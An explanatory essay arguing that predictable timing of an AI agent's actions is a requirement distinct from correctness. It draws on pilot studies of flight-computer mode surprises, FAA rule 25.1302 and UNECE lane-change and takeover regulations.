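# Predicting When an AI Agent Will Act, as a Requirement Separate from Correctness

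## What it means to predict when an agent will act

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person with some freedom over how and when it does them. People mostly judge agents by whether they do the right thing. Whether a person can predict when an agent will act is a separate question, which aviation researchers were already studying in the 1980s as flight computers took over more of the flying. It has come up again with agents that run on a schedule, watch for events or choose when to start.

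Suppose an agent moves calendar entries once a day to clear up clashes, and every move is correct, meaning that the user wanted it or would accept it on seeing it. The user can still have trouble with this agent, but only because of when it acts.

*Correctness* means that the user wants or accepts the action, regardless of when it happens. *Appropriate timing* means that the action happens when it suits the user. *Predictable timing* means that the user can tell beforehand when the agent will act, or that it will not act yet.

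Correctness, appropriate timing and predictable timing can each fail while the other two hold. An agent that updates the calendar at 18:00 every evening, after the user has stopped work, fails only on correctness if it moves a dental appointment to a day when the practice is closed. If its changes are correct but it runs at 10:00 every day, when the user is always sharing the calendar on a client call, only appropriate timing fails. The user knows exactly when the entries will move but wants them to move later. Only predictable timing fails if the agent makes correct changes during lulls in the user's work, because each lull is a good time for a change but the user can't tell, even a minute before, when it will happen.

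Recent research on agents that act unasked has mostly dealt with choosing suitable moments to act. One of the design principles in *When Should an AI Act?* (2026) is "temporal appropriateness", under which an agent should distinguish moments that invite support from moments that call for waiting. *ProActor* (2026), a method for training agents to schedule tasks, separates which action to take, how to fill in its details and when to carry it out. It scores timing against reference windows in which the action counts as ready, because a late action has no proactive value and an early one may lack the information it needs. The agent that waits for lulls could do very well by either standard, since neither measures whether the user expected the action.

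### The calendar agent in numbers

Suppose the agent acts once a day at a minute drawn at random from the day's 1,440, and the user edits the calendar for the same ten minutes daily. The chance that the agent acts during the editing is 10/1440, or about 0.7% a day. That sounds negligible. Over 250 days, roughly a working year, the chance of at least one collision is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{1440}\right)^{250} \approx 0.82,$$

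and it passes one half on the hundredth day.

In a collision, the user sees a free slot on Thursday at 15:00 and drags a meeting into it just after the agent has filled it. Both acted sensibly on what they had seen. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls an action "stale" if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but is no longer valid on the screen that receives it. In the calendar example, the stale action is the user's edit.

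The user cannot lower the risk from the random agent by editing at another hour, because a collision is equally likely in every ten-minute period of the day. If an agent always acts at 18:00, a user who edits from 17:55 to 18:05 will collide with it every day, which is far worse than with the random agent. But once the user learns the time, they can reduce the chance of a collision to zero by starting at 17:30 instead.

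An engineer would probably use a lock instead, so that the agent waits while anyone is editing. A lock works well against overwritten entries, so some harms from surprises can be fixed without predictable timing. But it doesn't help a user who wants to print the week's plan once the agent has finished, or to check a move before the new invitations go out.

### What people do with a forecast

Those two users want the forecast so they can prepare and intervene. Suppose a user knows that the agent makes its moves at 18:00. At 17:45 they can enter Thursday's school run so that the agent takes it into account, and at 18:00 they can be at the desk to stop a move that looks wrong.

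People also use forecasts to keep out of the way, and American factory law has had to define how much warning is enough. A federal rule requires employers to disconnect certain machines during servicing if an "unexpected" start-up could injure someone. In *Reich v. General Motors Corporation* (1996), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered three machines that workers had serviced with the power still connected. Opening the gates to these machines switched them off, and restarting them took eight to twelve steps that a worker inside would have seen or heard. The court ruled that a start-up is not unexpected if the worker has enough warning to know it is imminent and to leave in time, rejecting the Secretary of Labor's argument that the word covers any start-up the worker had not planned.

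An accident at an Ohio toilet-paper factory, described in the Sixth Circuit's *Sofidel America v. Chavez-DeRemer* (2026), shows the same need. The machine sounded an alarm three times before its rollers crept forward, but gave no alarm before they moved in reverse. A worker clearing a jam told his assistant to run it in reverse. The rollers started at once, while he was "expecting a beep", and caught his hand. The machine made the movement he had asked for, but before he was ready for it. The forward alarm may even have made matters worse, by leading him to expect a sound before any movement. (The court set aside the two contested safety citations because the decision under review had not cited enough evidence that the company knew its employees were doing this job in pairs.)

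The fourth use of a forecast is to let people notice when an expected action has not happened. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe airliners that flew past the point where they should have begun to descend. Only a crew that expects the descent at that point can notice that it is missing. Likewise, a user whose agent runs at 18:00 and who still sees a clash at 18:05 knows that something has broken, whereas a user of the random agent cannot be sure until midnight.

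For reasons like these, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues) treats mutual predictability as necessary for coordinated work between people and machines.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A user can fail to foresee an action for different reasons. Sometimes the user does not know the trigger, the event or condition that causes the agent to act. Suppose the calendar agent moves morning meetings whenever the traffic forecast worsens, and nobody has told the user. The agent will seem capricious to the user even though it always follows this rule.

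Watching an agent for longer may not help a user much in predicting when it will act. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses an observer who sees what an agent does but not its internal model of the world, and who must predict its decision under changed conditions. The paper calls the agent "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision as provably worse than another, and "strongly predictable" only if the observer can identify the single best one. The analysis covers which decision the agent takes, not when it takes it, but a user trying to infer a hidden trigger from a few weeks of meetings the agent moved has much the same problem.

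In other cases the user knows what triggers the agent but can't predict when the trigger will occur. For example, an agent might reschedule a meeting as soon as a participant declines. The user can't know when a colleague will decline, but does know that the agent will leave the meeting alone until someone does. Knowing when the agent won't act is often the more useful part of a forecast.

The delay between trigger and action can vary too. According to *Scheduled tasks*, Snowflake's documentation for its coding agent, the software adds a random delay of under two minutes to scheduled start times. This hardly affects planning, because the user can keep 18:00 to 18:02 clear instead of just 18:00. A delay without a known limit is harder to plan around. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a scheduled prompt that comes due while the agent is busy waits until the current turn ends, however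 long that takes.

One system can combine several of these. If a Claude Code user asks for a repeating task without giving an interval, the model chooses each wait, between one minute and one hour, based on what it has just observed. The user therefore cannot predict at noon what it will be doing at three. But at the end of each pass, the program prints the chosen wait and the reason for it, so the user knows when to expect the next run.

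The remedy depends on which kind of uncertainty a user faces. Explaining the rule is enough when the trigger is hidden, but it doesn't help with a colleague who may decline at any moment. In that case, the user needs some notice between the event and the action. When the delay varies, the most useful thing to publish is its upper limit.

### Whether timing already belongs to correctness

Engineers who build control software will object that timing is part of correctness. This is the standard view in real-time computing. *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?* (Stankovic and Ramamritham, 1990) defines real-time systems as those whose correctness depends on when the results appear as well as on their logic. An airbag that inflates two seconds after the crash has failed, even if it inflates perfectly. By that standard, the random calendar agent has no extra defect, only a poor or missing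 specification. If the specification requires 18:00, an agent that moves entries at 11:07 is incorrect in the ordinary sense, and no second requirement is needed. The definition of correctness given earlier leaves out timing, but that doesn't answer the objection, since anyone can define the word to include it.

A specification can fix the timing of an action exactly and still leave the user unable to foresee when it will happen. Stankovic and Ramamritham call a system "predictable" if it is possible to show that it meets its requirements, given stated assumptions about failures and workload. One of their examples is a system that begins to handle any interrupt (a signal that needs the processor's immediate attention) within 30 microseconds. The 30 microseconds are counted from the interrupt's arrival, so the guarantee doesn't help anyone predict when an interrupt will arrive.

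Claude Code's scheduler is a more everyday case. Anthropic shifts the start times so that thousands of sessions don't call its servers at the same instant. Except for tasks that run every five minutes, a recurring task starts late by up to half the time until its next run, capped at 30 minutes. If the runs are evenly spaced, the delay is the same every time. The desktop version uses a smaller delay, which Anthropic describes as deterministic, with each task always starting at the same offset.

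A daily task set for 18:00 in Claude Code might start at 18:23 every evening until it expires after a week. The software would be following its specification, but a user who had read "18:00" and sat down to edit at 18:15 would be surprised when the task started. Newer versions print the time of the next run beside the schedule, so the user can foresee the start even though the timing is unchanged. The user could also have learned the offset by watching for a few evenings, so regular timing helps even when nobody explains it.

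Accident research has made the same distinction. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, examines MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal crashes. Pulling back on the control column stopped the autopilot from pushing the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS. Pilots who could not tell which system was at work could not predict whether pulling back would help, although the design was completely predictable to its designers. The example supports the reply by analogy, because it is about how the aircraft would respond and only partly about when it would act.

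A defender of the objection could add the user to the specification, so that it requires the agent to act at 18:00 and the user to be able to say so beforehand. This is a fair reply, but it means conceding that predictability is a separate requirement, since the second clause adds exactly that. The second clause also needs a different kind of test. A log of start times can prove that an agent was punctual, but testing whether people could foresee its actions requires collecting their forecasts and scoring them.

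The cases that follow will test the reply. They would support it if they include systems that did the right thing, on time by their own rules, and still caught people unprepared. The reply would look weak if every harmful surprise came from a system that missed its specified time or acted at a plainly bad moment, because existing requirements cover both.

### Modes and the pilots' questions

To predict what an agent will do, a user often has to know its mode, a setting that determines how it responds and what it may do by itself. The calendar agent might have one mode in which it only proposes moving entries and another in which it moves them. A user who thinks the agent is only proposing moves when it is making them has what researchers call mode confusion, and will be surprised even if they know exactly when the agent is scheduled to act.

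Much of the early work on this problem dealt with airline crews. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, a highly automated aircraft for its day. Later researchers credit Wiener with three questions that pilots kept asking about the automation: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Woods and Sarter added others they had heard, including how the pilot had got into the present mode. Only the question about what comes next requires a prediction, and it leaves out the time. Woods and Sarter included the time in their account of what cockpit displays should show, which lists "what should happen next and when".

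## Airline pilots and flight computers that changed mode by themselves

The pilots who kept asking what the automation would do next were using a flight management system, a set of computers that can guide an airliner along a stored route from shortly after takeoff to landing. Pilots use a keyboard with a small screen to enter the whole plan, including the route, the cruising altitude, and the speeds and altitudes to meet along the way. They use a separate panel to dial in single values, such as an altitude or a heading, and press a button for the mode that will fly the plane to that value.

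In *vertical navigation* mode, the computer calculates a path from the stored plan and flies the climbs and descents without further commands. It also calculates the top of descent, the point where the aircraft should leave its cruising altitude. *Level change* mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel and holds the airspeed by adjusting the pitch of the nose, so the rate of climb depends on the engines' thrust. In *vertical speed* mode, the pilot chooses the rate of climb or descent and the aircraft holds it. *Altitude hold* mode keeps the aircraft level.

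Many mode changes happen because a pilot presses a button. The rest are uncommanded mode transitions, which have two main causes in aircraft, one of which is reaching a target. For example, an aircraft climbing to 6,000 feet switches to a mode that holds that altitude when it gets there. If it is passing 3,000 feet and climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, the crew can work out that the switch is about two minutes away. They also need to remember the switch afterwards, because they must select a climb mode again when a controller clears them to climb higher.

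The other cause is crossing a protection limit. Suppose a pilot in vertical speed mode selects a higher climb rate than the engines can sustain. The aircraft holds that rate and loses airspeed. Once the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system switches to level change mode, which abandons the chosen rate to recover the airspeed. The climb rate can change sharply without anyone touching a control. To predict the switch, the pilot would have to know the limit and notice how fast the airspeed was approaching it.

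### What 135 pilots reported

In the 1980s Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots about the aircraft's automation. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they still didn't understand. Wiener wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the equipment worked "as advertised" and with high reliability, so faulty equipment doesn't explain these answers.

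Wiener's ratings didn't show what had surprised the pilots. To find out, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied (*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, 1993). In response to Wiener's two statements, 67% said the automation still surprised them and 45% said there were modes and features they didn't understand. Sarter and Woods say these ratings basically replicate Wiener's, though 45% is more than double Wiener's figure for the second statement.

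The pilots also described about 200 problems. The largest group, 63 reports, was about vertical navigation. Another 54 were about the computer rejecting data that pilots typed in, mostly because the airline was running three versions of the software at once. Uncommanded mode transitions accounted for 28 reports, and pilots mentioned the switch from vertical speed to level change most often.

Of the reports on vertical navigation, 38 concerned its logic and calculations. In 25 of these, pilots could not picture the path that the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path. Four reports described the computer's actions as surprisingly abrupt. In the other nine, the aircraft reached the top of descent but did not begin to descend.

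These counts are good evidence of what kinds of surprise occur, but not of how common each kind is. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and a pilot with a surprise to describe had more reason to fill in the form.

### A descent that did not start

Sarter and Woods describe one missed descent. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and had entered that altitude in the computer. When an air traffic controller told them to level off at 29,000 feet, they did so but left 31,000 in the computer.

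Later the aircraft reached the top of descent shown on the display. The autopilot, the autothrottle (which sets engine power) and vertical navigation were all on, yet the aircraft stayed level. While the pilots were working out why, they flew past the point and the airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The account doesn't explain the loss of speed, but the engines had probably gone to low power for a descent that never began. Sarter and Woods describe a similar case in which pilots forget to dial a lower altitude into the panel before the top of descent, and the aircraft also stays level and slows down.

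The pilots found the old entry and started the descent themselves. By then the aircraft was well above the planned path, and the computer made it descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back. The airspeed rose to its limit, and the steep descent set off an air traffic control alert.

A rate like that results from starting the descent late. If the planned path drops 2,000 feet a minute and the aircraft starts down three minutes late, it is 6,000 feet too high. Descending at 6,000 feet a minute, it closes the gap by only 4,000 feet a minute, because the path is dropping too, and takes a minute and a half to catch up.

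The computer followed its programmed logic throughout. It was set for a cruise at 31,000 feet, so it presumably did not treat level flight at 29,000 feet as a cruise from which to descend. Once the descent began, it rejoined the stored path, as it was designed to do. The display gave the crew a false forecast, because it marked the point where the descent should begin even though the computer was not going to descend there.

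The case doesn't show whether predictable timing needs its own requirement. The crew wanted the descent, so the action was correct in the sense used here, but it came at a bad time, and a requirement for appropriate timing would have been enough to rule it out. The switch from vertical speed to level change is a better test. Giving up an unsustainable climb is correct, and the moment when the speed leaves its safe range is a reasonable time to do it, but pilots still reported being surprised. However, Sarter and Woods name only a potential consequence of the switch, a dramatic change in the rate of climb or descent.

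Related surprises have contributed to accidents. Sarter and Woods discuss the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, in which the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. At that distance, the selection also put the aircraft into a mode called "open descent", which sets the engines to idle and ignores altitude limits stored in the flight plan. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling. The pilot did give a command, and the resulting mode was wrong for the situation, so the failure involved much more than timing. But the command's effect depended on exactly when the pilot gave it, and the pilot probably didn't know that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the earlier altitude.

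### Asking pilots what would happen next

Surveys depend on what pilots remember and choose to report. Sarter and Woods therefore had 20 airline pilots fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, which took about an hour. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew with an instructor, who also played the air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and said. The scenario included tasks that would expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the automation. When the aircraft was about to change its behaviour, for instance by levelling off, the experimenters asked the pilot which mode indications they expected to see.

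Most pilots handled routine tasks, such as changing the route, without difficulty. They did worse at saying what the system would do next.

During the takeoff roll, one indication shows that the autothrottle is driving the engines to takeoff power. At 64 knots a second indication replaces it, and from then on the pilot can move the throttle levers by hand. Only five of the 20 pilots expected to see both indications. Twelve mentioned one, and three mentioned neither.

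If the crew abandons a takeoff below the 64-knot limit, the pilot who pulls the thrust levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. When the experimenters asked the pilots how they would stop at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting it. One of the four who did knew the step only as standard procedure, not what it was for.

Another question tested almost nothing but knowledge of timing. The go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away, becomes available when the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet with the autothrottle armed. Five pilots knew the height. Eight knew that the mode depended on reaching some height but not which one, so they couldn't tell when it would become available. Four had no idea, and three named a different trigger.

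The experimenters also asked what would happen if the pilot chose too steep a climb in vertical speed mode. Pilots had reported the resulting mode transition most often in the survey, and 11 of the 20 pilots in the experiment could not give the right answer.

A similar missed descent happened in the simulator. Before switching on the automatic approach mode, a pilot must dial a lower altitude into the panel, or the aircraft will stay level. Eight pilots forgot, five of them from the experienced group, and they were surprised when the descent did not start. Later the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The indicators for that signal disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but the observer roughly estimated that some took several minutes to notice.

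These results probably overstate how well pilots predict timing. The experimenters asked about mode indications just before a transition, which revealed that something was about to change. The answers show whether pilots knew *what* would come next, but not whether they would have anticipated it unprompted. Sarter and Woods raise a similar objection to another method, stopping the simulator to question the pilot, because the question hints at what matters.

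Sarter and Woods later studied the Airbus A320, whose automation had more autonomy and authority than that of the earlier aircraft. They first collected pilots' reports of surprises and then observed pilots in a simulator that reproduced complete flights. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) found that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. They suggest that the system's greater autonomy and the closer links between its parts may explain this.

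### How many of the surprises were about timing

Sarter and Woods sorted the 737-300 reports by the part of the system involved. The table instead sorts the main groups of surprises by which of the pilots' expectations failed: what the system would do, when it would do it, or why it was doing it.

| Problem reported | Reports | Expectation that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Descent did not start at the expected point | 9 | When |
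| Uncommanded mode transition | 28 | When, often together with what and why |
| Pilot could not picture the calculated path | 25 | What, when or why, depending on the case |
| Flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to pitch the aircraft) gave commands that seemed wrong or abrupt | 11 | What and why |
| A value entered on one screen page did not carry over to another | 9 | What |
| Approach mode would not disengage | 6 | What |

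Only the nine missed descents, less than 5% of the roughly 200 reports, are plainly about timing. A few more missed descents are among ten reports about keeping track of target values. Adding all the uncommanded transitions and all the paths that pilots couldn't picture brings the total to about 30%, but this overstates the share of timing problems, since many of those pilots would have been just as puzzled if they had known the moment in advance. Most of the remaining reports concern typing in data, choosing between methods or using rare features.

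A surprise about what a flight computer does can look much like a surprise about when it acts. For example, a pilot lowers the cruising speed on one page of the computer, but the descent page keeps the old, higher speed. At the top of descent, the pilot expects the aircraft to slow down, but it speeds up. The speed changes when the pilot expected it to, but in the opposite direction.

The counts may still understate how much timing matters, because pilots need to predict mode changes to use their displays well. An airliner has a small indicator that shows the current mode, but crews have many other things to watch and little reason to check it unless they expect a change. Sarter and Woods argue that pilots don't need to watch the indicator continuously if they can predict when the mode will change and look then.

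Highlighting the change does not fully solve this. On Boeing displays, a green box appears briefly when the mode changes, so it gives no advance notice. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) also cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of the changes. In a study by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois of how pilots monitor the 747-400's automation, Mumaw (2000) suggested that monitoring may break down because pilots scan the instruments poorly or because they have wrong expectations of what the system will do. If wrong expectations are the main reason, a more noticeable box would solve only part of the problem.

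Woods and Sarter report that crews mostly detect a misunderstanding of the automation when the aircraft does something unexpected, which may leave too little time to recover. They also report that surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Better training would directly address only the gaps in understanding.

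### Whether training and experience cure the surprises

An airline might reply that these pilots simply needed more practice, and the survey by Sarter and Woods gives this some support. The table shows the share of pilots in each group who agreed with the two statements.

| Pilots | "Things still surprise me" | "There are modes I don't understand" |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,200 hours on the 737-300 | 79% | 51% |
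| 1,200 hours or more | Under half | About 25% |
| No earlier aircraft with similar automation | 72% | 54% |
| Earlier aircraft with similar automation | 42% | 11% |

Experience seems to help with understanding more than with surprises. The last row covers only the 19 pilots who had earlier flown an aircraft with similar automation. About eight of them still met surprises and two said there were modes they didn't understand, so at least six reported surprises without reporting a gap in their understanding. That would fit the idea that knowing the rules isn't enough to predict when the automation will act. It would also fit overconfidence, which the simulator study gives some reason to suspect, since one pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

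About a decade after Wiener's survey, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999) reported a larger one in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. They sent 2,909 questionnaires to pilots flying the Boeing 757 and 767 for another airline and received 562 usable replies. These pilots had a median of 2,570 hours on the aircraft, compared with 1,100 in the second phase of Wiener's study. Their average response to the statement about surprises was 3.37, on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement. Wiener had found only slightly more agreement.

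Within this group, pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises, and the correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Total flying hours showed no such link, so time with the automation itself seems to reduce surprises without eliminating them. But the survey compared different pilots at one time, so it can't show that the extra hours caused the difference.

In a follow-up study, *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, the same research group concluded that such ratings reflect a mixture of personal experience and beliefs that pilots share. The researchers interviewed pilots who were about to train on the A320 and had not yet flown it. Those who had never flown any automated aircraft voiced the same concerns about automation as those who had, and automation surprises were among the topics. The researchers used these interviews to predict whether answers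 to ten of the survey's statements would cluster around one opinion or split into two camps. They were right about nine, including the statement about surprises.

This means that a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that many pilots have recently been surprised, or a stable rate over ten years that experience is useless. The descriptions of particular flights, and the simulator results for the eight pilots whose aircraft stayed level, are better evidence because they record events.

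In the simulator, the experienced pilots did clearly better than the trainees on only three of the tasks. One was predicting the switch out of vertical speed mode, which nine of the 14 experienced pilots and none of the six trainees did correctly. But five experienced pilots forgot to dial in the lower altitude before the approach.

Training managers told Woods and Sarter that courses cover a set of basic modes and leave pilots to learn the rest in service. Routine flights seldom produce the situations in which gaps in their knowledge matter, so pilots can go a long time without discovering them. Knowing how the system behaves may not be enough. After the question about abandoning a takeoff, three of the 20 simulator pilots could describe how the autothrottle behaves, but they had not used that knowledge when they needed it. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) still called automation surprises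 a significant safety concern.

Experience may also reduce surprises by teaching pilots to avoid the modes that cause them. When pilots in the simulator had to join a radio course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the panel, while five of the six trainees tried to use the stored route. Sarter and Woods note that the panel modes mostly respond to direct commands and don't start a sequence of actions by themselves. But the panel is also quicker and lets pilots keep their eyes up. At 29,000 feet, where there was more time, most of the experienced pilots chose vertical navigation. Experienced pilots report fewer surprises, but it is therefore hard to tell how much this is because they foresee the computer's actions better and how much because they give it fewer chances to act by itself.

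## Aircraft and driving rules that regulate the timing of automatic actions

A 2013 rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs, makes manufacturers as well as training departments responsible for the predictability of cockpit equipment (14 CFR 25.1302). For years, regulators had approved equipment with features known to lead crews into error, reasoning that training or procedures would compensate. *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the FAA advisory circular that accompanies the rule, calls that approach "often inappropriate".

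### "Predictable and unambiguous"

The rule covers equipment that the crew of a large aircraft uses from their seats. Where its behaviour matters to their work, that behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", in the words of eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the federal government's online text, as it stood in August 2026. The crew must also be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. The European counterpart, CS 25.1302, has the same wording apart from the spelling, as EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* shows. (EASA is the European Union's aviation safety agency.)

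The FAA's circular defines a system's behaviour as predictable if a trained crew has enough information to know what the system will do in foreseeable circumstances, when they act or the situation changes. It separates this behaviour from the program logic behind it, most of which the crew doesn't know or need to know. A manufacturer therefore can't satisfy the rule just by proving that the software always follows its logic.

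Other rules already dealt with correct function and with failure. Under 25.1301(a), equipment must perform its intended function. 25.1309(a) applies the same test to required equipment under foreseeable operating conditions, and 25.1309(c) covers warnings of unsafe operation. When a climb is too steep, the switch from vertical speed to level change is an intended function and nothing has failed, so a design could pass those tests and still surprise its pilots. Under 25.1302, the manufacturer also has to show that a trained pilot could have known the switch would happen. A similar rule for autopilots and related equipment, 25.1329(i), requires a design that minimises crew confusion about how the system behaves (quoted in US Department of Transportation, 2013).

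It is less clear how far "predictable" covers when an action happens. The rule sets no notice period. The circular comes closest to addressing timing when it advises that displays should show the states the automation has scheduled. It explains this advice with the pilots' old question, "What is it going to do next?" It also warns that long or variable delays between a command and its response can make a system harder to use. If a delay is noticeable and safety depends on the crew knowing about it, the equipment must show that the response is pending.

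The advice is weaker for uncommanded mode transitions. The display should give the crew enough information to be aware of the change, and a light that comes on at the moment of the change could arguably do that. A separate provision may help in the climb example, because it requires a system nearing its operating limit to inform the crew. A pilot who sees the airspeed approaching its limit has at least some warning of the mode change.

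The circular also excludes "automatic systems", which need little or no human interaction, such as computers that control the engines. This makes sense for a device whose actions the crew never has to plan around, but it is risky because a manufacturer may wrongly believe that crews won't need to think about a system. MCAS on the 737 MAX also activated without a pilot's command, and pilots needed to know what it would do.

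### What a manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which features need close scrutiny. A feature gets more scrutiny if it is new, complex or closely tied to other systems, so a new but simple feature will probably need less than one that is both new and complex. The manufacturer then draws up a table listing the requirements that apply to each feature and the method for proving that the feature meets them.

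A manufacturer can use analysis, simulation or flight tests as proof. Analysis alone is not enough for a new way of managing what the displays show, so the manufacturer should also have crews work through typical situations in a simulator or in flight. If it uses analysis to show that crews can intervene, it must describe the analysis thoroughly and explain how it decided that each means of intervening suits the task.

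The guidance on predictable behaviour is qualitative. For instance, it recommends a simple design and a display that always shows the current mode, but it sets no minimum share of pilots who must be able to predict a mode change. A design could therefore pass because test crews handled a transition well, even if few of them had expected it. Asking pilots beforehand what they expect, as Sarter and Woods did, would reveal how many predicted the transition.

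### Lane changes and takeovers measured in seconds

Driving rules are more exact about time. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes technical rules that dozens of countries use to approve vehicles. Three of these rules limit when a car may act.

Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including systems that change lanes at the driver's request. The driver makes the request by, for example, switching on the indicator, according to a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. In the version that took effect in 2018, the car may begin to cross the line only between three and five seconds after the request. The minimum gives other drivers time to see the indicator. The maximum prevents a lane change long after the request, when the driver may have forgotten it.

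Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations, covers systems that drive in a lane for long periods while the driver does something else. When the driver has to take back control, the system issues a request to take over. Under the original text, if the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins a fallback manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop.

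UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching the road and stays responsible. It distinguishes manoeuvres by who starts them. The driver may command a manoeuvre or confirm one that the system has proposed. If the system starts a manoeuvre itself, the driver must get "sufficient notice to react", which the 2024 text put at three seconds or more "where possible".

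| Interval | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79 (2018 text): driver switches on the indicator, car starts to cross the line | 3 s | 5 s |
| Regulation 157 (2020 text): car asks the driver to take over, fallback manoeuvre begins | 10 s | No fixed number |
| Regulation 171 (2024 text): indicator comes on, car starts to cross the line | 3 s, with exceptions | No fixed number |
| Regulation 171 (2024 text): driver looks away from the road, car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | No fixed number | 18 s |

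The 18 seconds in the last row is the sum of three limits that apply above 10 km/h. The car must ask the driver to look at the road within five seconds, make the request more insistent within another three, and start the stopping procedure within ten more. The car may skip stages, so there is no minimum. Regulation 157 sets a minimum to protect drivers who need time to return to the task, and it lets them know how long they have to prepare. The limits here protect everyone from a driver who isn't going to return, and people can conclude that something has gone wrong if the car exceeds them.

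The table omits Regulation 171's three-second notice to the driver because the World Forum has since adopted a supplement that removes references to system-initiated manoeuvres from the original version (GlobalAutoRegs). A first series of amendments, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), introduced rules for those manoeuvres and became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). In June 2026 the countries that apply the regulation adopted a second series, which covers system-initiated manoeuvres on roads other than motorways (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

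### One lane change, second by second

Suppose a car with an assistance system comes up behind a slow lorry, and the system proposes moving to the next lane. Under the 2024 text of Regulation 171, the lane change might go as follows.

| Seconds from crossing the line | Event | What the driver can foresee |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | A display proposes the lane change | Nothing will happen without a confirmation |
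| −6 | The driver confirms | The car will move over if the lane is clear |
| −3 | The indicator comes on | The car will cross the line in about three seconds |
| −1 | The car starts moving sideways | The change is under way |
| 0 | A front tyre crosses the line | |
| +3 | The rear wheels are across | |
| +5 | The car is steady in its new lane and the indicator goes off | |

The regulation specifies only the three seconds between the indicator and the crossing, and the other times are made up for illustration. That interval can be shorter if national traffic rules allow it and other road users still get enough notice.

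The notice period ends when the tyre crosses the line, not when the car first moves sideways. The driver feels the car move before then, in this example two seconds after the indicator comes on. Anyone copying such a rule has to decide which event counts as the action, because the stated notice period can be longer than the warning the person experiences.

The driver's confirmation doesn't determine exactly when the lane change starts either. The system may go ahead only if the lane is clear and the reason for the change still exists, and the regulation doesn't limit the wait in seconds. Like the calendar user waiting for a colleague to decline, a driver who has confirmed knows what will trigger the action but not when. If the system cancels a lane change that it has begun to signal, it must inform the driver with a light plus a sound or vibration, so the driver doesn't keep expecting the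 change.

Without the first two events, the system would start this manoeuvre itself. The driver's three seconds would then serve as both notice and time to veto the manoeuvre, because any steering input by the driver must override the system, and overriding it must take no more than 50 newtons of force.

The UNECE regulation also requires a manoeuvre to be "predictable and manageable for other road users", who have no display and can't confirm anything. It limits mode changes that the driver didn't command. Only a deliberate action by the driver can turn the system on, and when the driver turns it off, no other system may automatically take over continuous control of the car's speed or steering.

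### Emergencies

Three seconds is too long to wait before an emergency stop. Under Regulation 171, a collision is imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't prevent it. At 100 km/h, a car braking at that rate needs about 77 metres to stop. Without braking, it travels 83 metres in three seconds, so a car that gave a warning three seconds before braking would reach the obstacle before it began to slow down.

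The rules let some automatic actions happen without notice. Under Regulation 171, an active assistance system may not switch off or suppress emergency braking. The system must normally keep its own braking manageable for the driver and the traffic behind, but it may brake harder when safety requires it. Under the original text of Regulation 157, the ten-second wait before the fallback manoeuvre does not apply if the system or the vehicle fails severely.

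Regulation 79 allows emergency steering, but under an amendment reproduced by MarkLines, the automatic manoeuvre must not take the car off the road or, where there are lane markings, across them. If the emergency arises while the driver is changing lanes, the system may steer the car back into its original lane. Under Regulation 171, once emergency braking has brought the car to a standstill, the assistance system may not drive off again without input from the driver.

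A driver can't predict when any of these actions will happen, but can know beforehand what would trigger them and roughly what the car would do. This is a reasonable model for an exception to a notice requirement, because it gives up notice only where waiting would defeat the action's purpose. Such an exception would be much harder to justify for an action that is merely more useful when done sooner.

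### Notice beforehand or an explanation afterwards

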